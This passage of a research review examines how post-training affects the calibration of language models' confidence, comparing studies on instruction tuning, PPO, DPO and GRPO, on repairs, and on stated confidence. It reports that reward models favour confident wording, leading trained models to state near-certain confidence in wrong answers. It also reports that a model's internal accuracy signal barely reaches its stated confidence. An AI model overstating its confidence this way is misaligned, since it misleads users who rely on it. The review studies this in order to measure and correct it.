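After testing the Pythia models, Zhu and colleagues ran an experiment on instruction tuning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model separately on two datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions and responses, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant has conversations written by volunteers, and the experiment used 11,000 single exchanges in English from it. For a fair comparison, they cut the datasets to the same size and trained for three epochs, or passes through the data.

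They also compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They tested each model on the same three tasks as Pythia: next-token prediction, names in Wikipedia text and MMLU.

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca raised ECE the most, and OpenAssistant raised it less. ECE generally kept rising with each epoch, but with LoRA the rise was often only about 0.001. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so it doesn't explain these differences. On MMLU, the first epoch of full fine-tuning on OpenAssistant and of LoRA on Alpaca improved on the base model's calibration. Zhu and colleagues suggest this was because the model had become better at following instructions. With full fine-tuning, later epochs made calibration worse again.

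This looks like the overfitting that miscalibrated the image classifiers Guo and colleagues tested. A model trained three times on the same small dataset can lower its training loss by assigning higher probability to those exact responses, which doesn't help on new text. LoRA limits how closely the model can fit the examples.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. When they plotted the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters and OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. But a language model wrote Alpaca and people wrote OpenAssistant, and models tend to write more predictable text. Training on predictable text could raise a model's confidence even if the topics were just as varied.

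Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model, using the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm and a reward model trained on responses that GPT-4 had ranked. Three epochs hardly changed ECE, so they concluded that RLHF might not further harm the calibration of a model that has already been through instruction tuning.

That conclusion rests on a mild form of RLHF. They used LoRA for this stage too, after finding that it limits the damage to calibration. Their learning rate was about a twentieth of their rate for instruction tuning with LoRA. They also started from the instruction-tuned model with the worst calibration, which left less room for calibration to get worse.

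### The Mistral and Zephyr models

Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they measured semantic confidence in full-sentence answers from three related models. They compared the base model Mistral 7B, a Zephyr model that other developers had made from it by instruction tuning, and a third model that had also been through DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

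The choice of confidence measure may explain part of the disagreement. Instruction tuning may shift a model's next-token probabilities toward the style of an assistant's reply, which can make them too confident on Wikipedia text without changing the model's preferred answers. Semantic confidence is unaffected by such changes in wording. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues also found worse calibration in the probabilities of MMLU's option letters.

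The amount of training probably matters more. Instruction tuning did little harm in the LoRA experiments, which is consistent with its good result in the Zephyr models. The DPO model's preference training updated all of its parameters, whereas Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for theirs. Neither comparison isolates the training objective, because preference training followed instruction tuning and used different data in both.

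### Three training methods from one starting point

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the training objective. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. Each copy trained for 1,600 steps on the same seven tasks, with 5,000 examples per task.

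Four of the tasks had fixed options, so Xie and colleagues used the answer probability as the confidence. The other three were GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA, one with supporting documents and one without. For these, they used a reworded version of P(True), asking the model whether its answer was correct and dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

The training also covered these verdicts. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the right verdict, GRPO gave a reward of 1 for it, and DPO trained the model to prefer it to the wrong one. The averages over the seven tasks were:

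| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The averages only partly support this, since both methods improved calibration, as measured by ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. Almost all of DPO's drop in AUROC came from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Average AUROC over the other six tasks barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.811.

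Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, and their detailed results support this. On the four tasks with fixed options, the starting model's ECE was on average about 92% of what a model with the same accuracy would have if it were certain of every answer. After GRPO or DPO, it was about 96%. The models had therefore moved slightly closer to complete certainty, even though their ECE had fallen.

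The difference between the objectives is clearest on TriviaQA without documents. The table below sorts each model's answers by confidence, divides them into ten equal groups and shows the third to the seventh. Each cell gives accuracy, then average confidence.

| Group, from least confident | Starting model | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 24%, 0.234 | 17%, 0.000 | 15%, 0.228 |
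| 4th | 34%, 0.977 | 30%, 0.000 | 23%, 0.312 |
| 5th | 45%, 1.000 | 44%, 0.011 | 44%, 0.457 |
| 6th | 59%, 1.000 | 67%, 0.959 | 64%, 0.644 |
| 7th | 74%, 1.000 | 79%, 1.000 | 81%, 0.784 |

After GRPO, confidence jumps from almost zero to almost one as accuracy passes 50%. A reward for correct verdicts should produce this jump, because the reward is highest if the model always replies "Yes" when more than half of the answers are right and always replies "No" when fewer are. A reward for correct answers favours certainty for the same reason. Log loss is instead lowest when confidence equals the true probability that an answer is right, and supervised fine-tuning brought confidence fairly close to that probability.

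This is the most direct evidence that the training objective matters, because the starting model and tasks were the same. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning and, as the table shows, was too certain before this training. GRPO therefore preserved its extreme confidence and moved the jump to a better place. The experiment doesn't show how much GRPO would worsen the calibration of a well-calibrated base model.

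Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compare a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. Their calibration plots for MMLU show a well-calibrated base model and significant overconfidence in all three versions. So overconfidence can appear after supervised fine-tuning alone, as it did in the experiments with LLaMA. The plots don't isolate each method's contribution.

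### How preference training could reward confidence

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute aligned models' poor calibration to "preference collapse", in which a model favours one response over another more strongly than people do. In the earlier DPO example with β = 0.1, people preferred response A to response B 60% of the time, but a model that started with even odds would end up choosing A about 98% of the time.

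Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model gives nearly all its probability to one letter whether or not that letter is correct. They plot the ECE of a Llama 3.1 8B model after pretraining, instruction tuning, DPO and their own repair. After DPO, its ECE was 0.195 on a mixture of three question sets.

Collapse is a plausible explanation, but their main experiments test repairs on finished models and don't vary the amount of collapse. One of their four models, Vicuna 7B (ECE 0.142), also fits the explanation poorly. They count it as an RLHF model, but its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

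A second explanation is that the reward model itself scores confident answers higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, first asked four released models to answer questions from CommonsenseQA and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two had only been instruction-tuned, and the other two were versions of them trained further with PPO or DPO. The versions with further training mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale, while the other two used a wider range.

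To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better response, marked "chosen", and a worse one, marked "rejected". They added a line to the end of each response with a random confidence, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and checked which response got the higher reward in four comparisons:

- the original chosen and rejected responses, with no confidence line;
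- the chosen response with low confidence and the rejected response with high confidence;
- two copies of the chosen response, one with high confidence and one with low;
- two copies of the rejected response, one with high confidence and one with low.

The paper reports results for the reward model ArmoRM and for a DPO model, which can also score responses because DPO trains it to rank them. Without a confidence line, both models mostly scored the chosen response above the rejected one. Adding high confidence to the rejected response made them prefer it much more often. When two responses were identical except for the confidence line, both models consistently favoured the one with high confidence, even when the response was a rejected one.

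The last comparison is the most revealing, because high confidence should count against a bad response. It tests correctness imperfectly, though, because people may reject a correct response for its length or tone. Leng and colleagues point out that datasets for training reward models generally lack prompts that ask for confidence, so the bias probably comes from a more general preference for confident text.

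### Training with a corrected reward

Leng and colleagues then tested the effect of this bias by training instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In one experiment they left the prompts unchanged, and in another they added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but kept the ordinary reward model. They also tested two repairs with prompts that asked for confidence.

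The first repair, PPO-M, changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues trained an existing reward model further on responses with random confidence lines, using the loss

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

R is the reward, "high" and "low" are the confidences attached to the response, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the reward model gives higher rewards to high confidence on chosen responses and to low confidence on rejected ones.

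The second repair, PPO-C, keeps the ordinary reward model but removes the confidence line before the reward model scores the response. It then adjusts the score r̂ according to the stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5).

Δ is a running average of recent scores. When Δ is 0 and a response scores 1, a confidence of 0.9 gives an adjusted reward of 1.8, and a confidence of 0.1 gives 0.2. If the response scores −1, the same confidences give −1.8 and −0.2. High confidence therefore gives a higher reward than low confidence only when the response scores above the running average.

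Neither repair needs an answer key. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it stated its confidence and answered without writing out reasoning. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Training | SciQ accuracy | SciQ ECE | SciQ AUROC | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | CommonsenseQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 87.3% | 0.093 | 0.607 | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
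| PPO, ordinary prompts | 91.1% | 0.068 | 0.651 | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO, prompts asking for confidence | 90.4% | 0.096 | 0.505 | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 89.8% | 0.027 | 0.612 | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 90.6% | 0.032 | 0.589 | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than instruction tuning alone, but their results for direct answers only weakly support this. In Llama 3, ECE fell on four of the six datasets, probably partly because accuracy improved. In Mistral, it rose on five of the six, but never by more than 0.02.

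PPO did much more harm when the prompts asked for confidence and the ordinary reward model scored the responses. On SciQ, the model was wrong 9.6% of the time and its ECE was 0.096, so it must have stated almost complete confidence in every answer. The same was nearly true on CommonsenseQA, and AUROC on both datasets fell almost to chance. PPO-M used the same kind of prompts with a corrected reward model and avoided most of this damage. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can cause a language model to overstate its confidence. The bias may matter less in ordinary RLHF, where prompts rarely ask for a numerical confidence.

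The repairs improved calibration much more than discrimination. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C had about a quarter of the ECE of ordinary PPO, but nearly the same AUROC. It had mostly learned to state lower confidence. On GSM8K without written reasoning, the PPO-C model got only 10% of questions right, but its average confidence was about 91%.

The form of the rewards may be one reason. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best confidence for a response is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the response beats the average. PPO-M has a similar problem. For a response that people choose with probability p, its loss is lowest when the reward gap between high and low confidence is ln(p / (1 − p)). High confidence then gets a higher reward whenever p is above one half, so the reward doesn't encourage intermediate values. A reward based on squared error would encourage them, and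 researchers have since used such rewards with reasoning models.

Leng and colleagues also added the two PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss and trained a DPO version of Mistral 7B further with this combined loss. This did improve discrimination. On GSM8K with written reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 and ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. On SciQ without reasoning, AUROC rose from 0.581 to 0.724, although ECE rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097. More training with the ordinary DPO loss on the same data gave AUROCs of only 0.595 and 0.522, so most of the gain came from the confidence comparisons.

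### Training on questions with known answers

Xiao and colleagues tried a more direct repair called calibration-aware fine-tuning. They trained each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and OpenBookQA (school science questions) to raise the probability of the correct answer's letter. They also designed a penalty for calibration error, but it made little difference here, so they left it out of the reported results. The repair is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a log loss on the same letter probabilities that they later tested.

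They compared it with temperature scaling on 2,000 new questions from the same sources and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not in the training data.

| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
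| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning gave the lowest ECE for every model on the familiar sources. On ARC-Challenge, it was clearly better for two models, but temperature scaling matched it for Llama and was slightly better for Vicuna. Accuracy rose by one to four points on the familiar sources, and the models did about as well as before on tests of which responses people prefer. Calibration can therefore improve without undoing the benefits of preference training. Xiao and colleagues did not measure discrimination.

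In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the text of the questions, and this time they kept the penalty. They grouped the training questions by the model's confidence, measured the accuracy in each group and trained the model's top probability towards that accuracy. For the Llama model, this raised accuracy on the familiar sources from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. Both parts were necessary. Without the penalty, accuracy reached 90% but calibration was poor. With only the penalty, ECE was almost zero, but the model guessed at random and got 25% right.

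Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE with a theory that a model above some accuracy threshold cannot be perfectly calibrated. That limit doesn't apply to the kind of ECE in the table, because a model that is right 83% of the time would have an ECE of zero if its confidence were always 0.83. The trade-off they observed between accuracy and calibration more likely came from how they trained the model.

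Xie and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning also served as a repair, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they used what they call self-distillation, training the model on its own correct answers instead of the datasets' answers. This avoided a loss of skill. On GSM8K, training on the dataset's solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on the model's own solutions from the same starting point raised it to 94.6%.

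In a test of the repair's usefulness, the model looked up documents for a TriviaQA question only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 had little effect, increasing the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. The repaired model got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy by looking up 58% of questions. But when both models looked up about a fifth of questions, the gain was 7.9 points before the repair and 8.3 after, so most of the practical benefit was better control over how often the model looked things up.

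These repairs improved calibration, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning damages it. The results differ because the models learned to predict different things. Alpaca and OpenAssistant contain general instructions and responses, while the repaired models trained on the same kinds of option letters and verdicts that the researchers later tested, so log loss acted directly on the tested probabilities. Repairing one kind of confidence this way may not improve the others.

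### Repairing the scale without labels

Luo and colleagues also tested a repair called Dual-Align. Like DACA, it uses the base model instead of an answer key to find a single temperature for the assistant, but it keeps the questions on which the two models disagree.

Luo and colleagues applied the last layer's output step to every earlier layer to see where the base model and the assistant diverge. This gives a rough set of option probabilities at each layer. When the two models chose the same answer, these probabilities differed little in any layer, but the assistant was more confident at the end, which they call confidence drift. When the models chose different answers, their probabilities suddenly diverged at some middle layer, which they call process drift.

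For questions with little sudden divergence between the models, Dual-Align mainly matches their final probabilities. When the divergence is larger, it gives more weight to comparing how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the remaining layers. It then chooses the temperature that gives the best overall match. On MMLU, this worked almost as well as using an answer key.

| Assistant | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, Dual-Align | ECE, temperature fitted with an answer key |
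|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The results were less consistent on medical questions, where Gemma's ECE fell from 0.371 to 0.129 with Dual-Align and to 0.069 with an answer key.

The success of Dual-Align and DACA suggests that much of the miscalibration in letter probabilities is an error of scale, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Dual-Align produces only a temperature, and any other method that found the same temperature would work just as well, so its success doesn't show that process drift causes overconfidence.

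### Which step is to blame, and was the information lost?

The studies reach different verdicts about which step does the most harm.

| Study | Kind of confidence | Step associated with the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Token and option probabilities | Instruction tuning, especially on synthetic data |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Semantic confidence | DPO |
| Leng and colleagues | Stated confidence | Preference training with a biased reward model |
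| Xiao and colleagues | Option probabilities | Preference training |
| Xie and colleagues | Option probabilities and yes-or-no verdicts | Reinforcement learning and DPO |
| Luo and colleagues | Option probabilities | Instruction tuning, DPO and GRPO |

No single step explains all of these results. Instruction tuning alone can cause overconfidence when a model overfits a small dataset. Rewards can further increase a model's certainty, and the evidence for this is strongest in experiments that changed only the reward or the objective. The finding that RLHF adds little has the weakest support, because it comes from one lightly trained model.

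A repair can succeed even if the original information was lost. When temperature scaling works, the problem was mainly how extreme the model's probabilities were, but supervised fine-tuning on labelled questions can teach a model new things, including how to judge answers. Xie and colleagues found that AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, which could therefore reflect recovery, new learning or both. They didn't test the base model, so it isn't clear whether the model ever had an AUROC that high before.

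Their starting model does give good evidence that an extremely overconfident model's probabilities can still carry information about correctness. On HellaSwag, eight of the ten confidence groups had an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, but accuracy in those eight ranged from 65% to 98%. AUROC was 0.809, so confidence still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the differences were too small for a user to notice.

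On TriviaQA without documents, supervised fine-tuning slightly lowered accuracy, from 54.2% to 52.5%, but raised the AUROC of the model's verdicts on its answers from 0.829 to 0.908. Because the model didn't answer more questions correctly, the training probably taught it to make better use of information it already had about its answers. This doesn't show that earlier post-training removed that ability, since the base model may never have had it.

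## Asking post-trained models to state their confidence

Most people who use a chat model see only its written replies. They can't read its answer probabilities or correct them with temperature scaling or further training, but they can ask the model how sure it is. Because the model writes its confidence as text, the number it gives might still be sensible after post-training has distorted its answer probabilities.

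### A model trained to state its confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed early on that a model can learn to state its confidence. They trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on about 10,000 problems, mostly involving addition and subtraction. Each example contained a problem, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic.

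Some test questions had several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. On these, stated confidence did better than the answer probability, with a Brier score of 0.220 against 0.374. The probability is divided among the right answers, so each one looks unlikely. On multiplication and division, the answer probability did better, with a score of 0.104 against 0.155. A single fixed confidence, chosen on the training problems, did as well as stated confidence there.

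GPT-3 did nearly as well with 50 examples in its prompt as it did after training. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the model already had some internal estimate of its accuracy and only needed to learn to express it.

### Asking chat models without training them

Tian and colleagues tested whether chat models could state their confidence without special training. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA.

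Several of the companies did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers mainly compared stated confidence with the semantic confidence of ten sampled replies. They also estimated P(True) from repeated "True" or "False" replies. As described earlier, the prompts for stated confidence called for one reply or two, one guess or several, and numbers or phrases. When a model gave two or four guesses, the most probable one counted as its answer. In another variant, the model reasoned in writing before guessing, and a second message then asked for the probability.

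The table gives the results for GPT-3.5. AUC here is not AUROC, and it rises with overall accuracy.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA ECE | SciQ ECE | TruthfulQA ECE | TriviaQA AUC | SciQ AUC | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sampled replies | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| P(True), from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.384 |
| One guess, one reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |
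| Four guesses, one reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.896 | 0.763 | 0.455 |
| One guess, two replies | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.483 |
| Four guesses, two replies | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 | 0.861 | 0.729 | 0.463 |
| Reasoning, two replies | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 | 0.830 | 0.683 | 0.551 |
| Phrase, values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.503 |
| Phrase, values fitted to accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.878 | 0.674 | 0.492 |

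Asking for four guesses in one reply cut ECE by more than half on every dataset. Tian and colleagues took the idea from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they first consider other answers. Having models state their confidence in phrases worked about as well as having them use numbers. Phrases whose probabilities were fitted on questions with known answers had the lowest ECE on two datasets, but that result is partly due to recalibration. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Asking for the probability in a second message made the single-guess prompt worse on all three datasets.

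For the other models, the next table compares sampled replies with four guesses in one reply. The first number in each cell is for sampling.

| Model | TriviaQA ECE | SciQ ECE | TruthfulQA ECE | TriviaQA AUC | SciQ AUC | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 | 0.950 → 0.959 | 0.820 → 0.815 | 0.462 → 0.619 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 | 0.915 → 0.814 | 0.786 → 0.667 | 0.418 → 0.377 |
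| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 | 0.882 → 0.890 | 0.762 → 0.711 | 0.319 → 0.473 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 | 0.865 → 0.816 | 0.707 → 0.648 | 0.407 → 0.465 |

Across all five models, ECE fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but AUC rose in only eight. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, ECE fell by between 43% and 61%, yet AUC fell on TriviaQA and SciQ. Claude 1's AUC fell on all three datasets. Some of these changes may come from changes in accuracy, since a model asked for four guesses may settle on a different answer. But the pattern suggests that asking models for their confidence mainly brought it closer to their actual accuracy, and much less reliably helped them give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

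Tian and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each kind of confidence, which helps to separate the two effects. After this rescaling, asking models for their confidence no longer had an advantage on TriviaQA. Confidence from sampled replies had a lower Brier score than confidence stated with four guesses for all five models (0.077 against 0.081 for GPT-4).

The results were different on TruthfulQA, where confidence estimated from sampled replies had Brier scores of 0.335 to 0.405 even after temperature scaling. A model would do better by always giving 50%, which scores 0.25. This is probably because a chat model can repeat the same misconception in all ten samples, which makes its semantic confidence exactly 1, and temperature scaling can't lower that. Stated confidence doesn't have this problem. GPT-4 chose noticeably less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other datasets, and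 with four guesses its Brier score was 0.245, compared with 0.362 for sampling.

These results don't show how much of a base model's calibration we can recover by asking the post-trained model to state its confidence. Tian and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's answer probabilities were generally worse calibrated in the chat version than in the base version. But they didn't report the base model's stated confidence, and the developers of the other four models had not released base versions.

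### Confidence that stays high

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on a wider range of tasks, including maths, law, ethics and reasoning about dates. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence, the models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. People express confidence in much the same way, so the models may be imitating their training text.

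GPT-4 did best of the five models, but its average AUROC over eight datasets was only 0.627, with an ECE of 0.180. GPT-3.5 had an average AUROC of 0.551 and an ECE of 0.377. GPT-4 had a much lower ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA when it gave a single guess in the earlier experiment. The two findings are compatible because a model that nearly always states 80% to 100% confidence will look well calibrated on any dataset where it is right 80% to 100% of the time, and badly overconfident on harder ones.

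On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 got 28% of the problems right with the simple prompt, and its ECE was 0.66. Asking it to reason first raised accuracy to 80% and cut ECE to 0.10. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence fell only from about 94% to about 90%, so its calibration improved almost entirely because it got more answers right. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, so its confidence became less useful for finding the remaining errors.

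With reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of these problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was therefore fairly low, at 0.064, but its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

Xiong and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses, and measured agreement among five sampled replies. Averages over five datasets were roughly as follows:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
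|---|---|---|
| Simple request for confidence | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning, then confidence | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Several guesses with probabilities | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Agreement among five replies with reasoning | 0.19 | 0.73 |

Asking for several guesses lowered the model's confidence and, on average, improved discrimination, but it also reduced average accuracy from about 51% to 45%. Agreement among replies ranked answers best, mainly because of GSM8K, where its AUROC was 0.927. Wrong solutions to a maths problem tend to end in different numbers, whereas a model with a mistaken belief about a fact can repeat it every time. This may be why sampling did so much better relative to stated confidence here than in the tests by Tian and colleagues, which covered only factual questions.

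Combining the two sources improved calibration further. In one method, GPT-4 listed its guesses in order of likelihood in each of five replies. Xiong and colleagues then fitted one probability to each answer so that the observed orderings became as likely as possible, using the rule

P(answer A is listed before answer B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Across six datasets, this gave an ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement. AUROC rose only from 0.669 to 0.676. Telling GPT-3.5 to be "confident" or "cautious" had little effect on either measure.

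These prompts all ask for confidence directly, but in ordinary replies a model would have to show doubt through its wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compares how decisively models word their claims with how confident they are in them. For example, if a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, its reply should hedge. The paper finds that post-trained models are poor at matching their wording to their confidence.

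### Stated confidence before and after post-training

To tell whether asking a model for its confidence undoes the effect of post-training, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training and found that it pushed stated confidence towards the top of the scale, probably in part because reward models give higher scores to confident responses. So post-training can also worsen the stated confidence that is supposed to compensate for its effects.

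Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with fully post-trained ones, using the six Llama, Qwen and Gemma pairs from their MMLU experiment. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer and measured confidence in that option. They did this for all four options, using P(True), a percentage and a seven-step scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". The average ECEs were:

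| Model and prompt | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

For every model and all three measures, ECE was higher in the post-trained version with the chat template than in the base version. P(True) had a lower ECE than the percentage in every case, and a lower ECE than the phrase in all but two. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5's stated confidence was better calibrated than its P(True).

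The use of all four options explains much of the difference. Only a quarter of the answers shown to the models were right, so a model that gives confidence c to every option has an ECE of |c − 0.25|. Consider two models that answer 75% of questions correctly and state 90% confidence in the answers they choose. If the first model also gives 90% to every other option, while the second gives those options 20%, they have these scores:

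| | ECE, chosen answers only | ECE, all four options |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every option | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 90% for the chosen option, 20% for the others | 0.15 | 0.125 |

The tests by Tian and colleagues couldn't distinguish these two models, because they covered only the answers a model would give. Judging all four options also tests whether a model will reject a wrong answer it has been shown. The post-trained models were poor at this, giving the four options percentages that added up to about 315% on average, or 79% per option. Since only one option in four is correct, ECE must be at least 0.54.

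It also makes the percentages look worse than the same models' letter probabilities, which must add up to 100% over the options, while separate judgements don't have to.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the log-probability of each possible percentage with its log-probability in a prompt without the question. They took the percentage whose log-probability rose most when the question was included, rather than the number the model wrote. This adjustment stops the method from favouring shorter labels, but it could select a number that the model would rarely write.

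None of this explains the rise from base to post-trained models, because both were tested the same way. The post-trained models may have become worse at judging their own choices, or more likely to endorse any answer they were shown. Calculating ECE for only the option each model preferred would help show which.

The results also don't contradict the main finding of Tian and colleagues, because a chat model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its sampled answers and still be worse calibrated than its base model's stated confidence. The base models were already poorly calibrated on this test, with an average ECE of 0.393 for percentages, and post-training made calibration worse.

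### Whose answer is it?

In the chat-template condition above, the answer appeared in the model's own turn, as if the model had just given it, and the user then asked how confident it was in "your answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the test with the question and answer together in the user's message, followed by a question about "the answer". The average changes from the second format to the first were:

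| Measure | Rise in confidence | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

Every model was more confident in an answer when it was presented as the model's own than when it was presented as the user's. The paper calls this "ownership bias" and suggests that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. Chat models tend to agree with their users, which should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

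The two prompts differ in wording as well as in who gives the answer, so the phrase "your answer" may account for some of the effect. In the MMLU test, the "own" answers also included options that the model would never have chosen. But the effect went in the same direction on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options. Confidence also rose in GPT-5.2, a newer commercial model, by 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases.

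Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. Xiong and colleagues had earlier tried a similar procedure, in which a model answers in one chat and judges the answer in a separate one. Of all their prompts, this one gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4.

It is less clear that the change makes models better judges of their own correctness. For percentages and phrases, ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence did, as would happen if the models just stated lower confidence for every answer.

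The Brier scores, where lower is better, are a more demanding test. Assigning 25% to every option would score 0.1875. When the answer was presented as the user's, the post-trained models averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. Only the phrases beat the constant guess on average, and they did so in only three of the six models. The base models' P(True) averaged 0.163.

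### An accuracy signal that doesn't reach the stated number

The models may still contain better information about their own correctness than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) looked for this information in the hidden states of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Miao and Ungar had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict that share before the model started to answer.

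In the Qwen2.5 7B base model, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy. A second probe could predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

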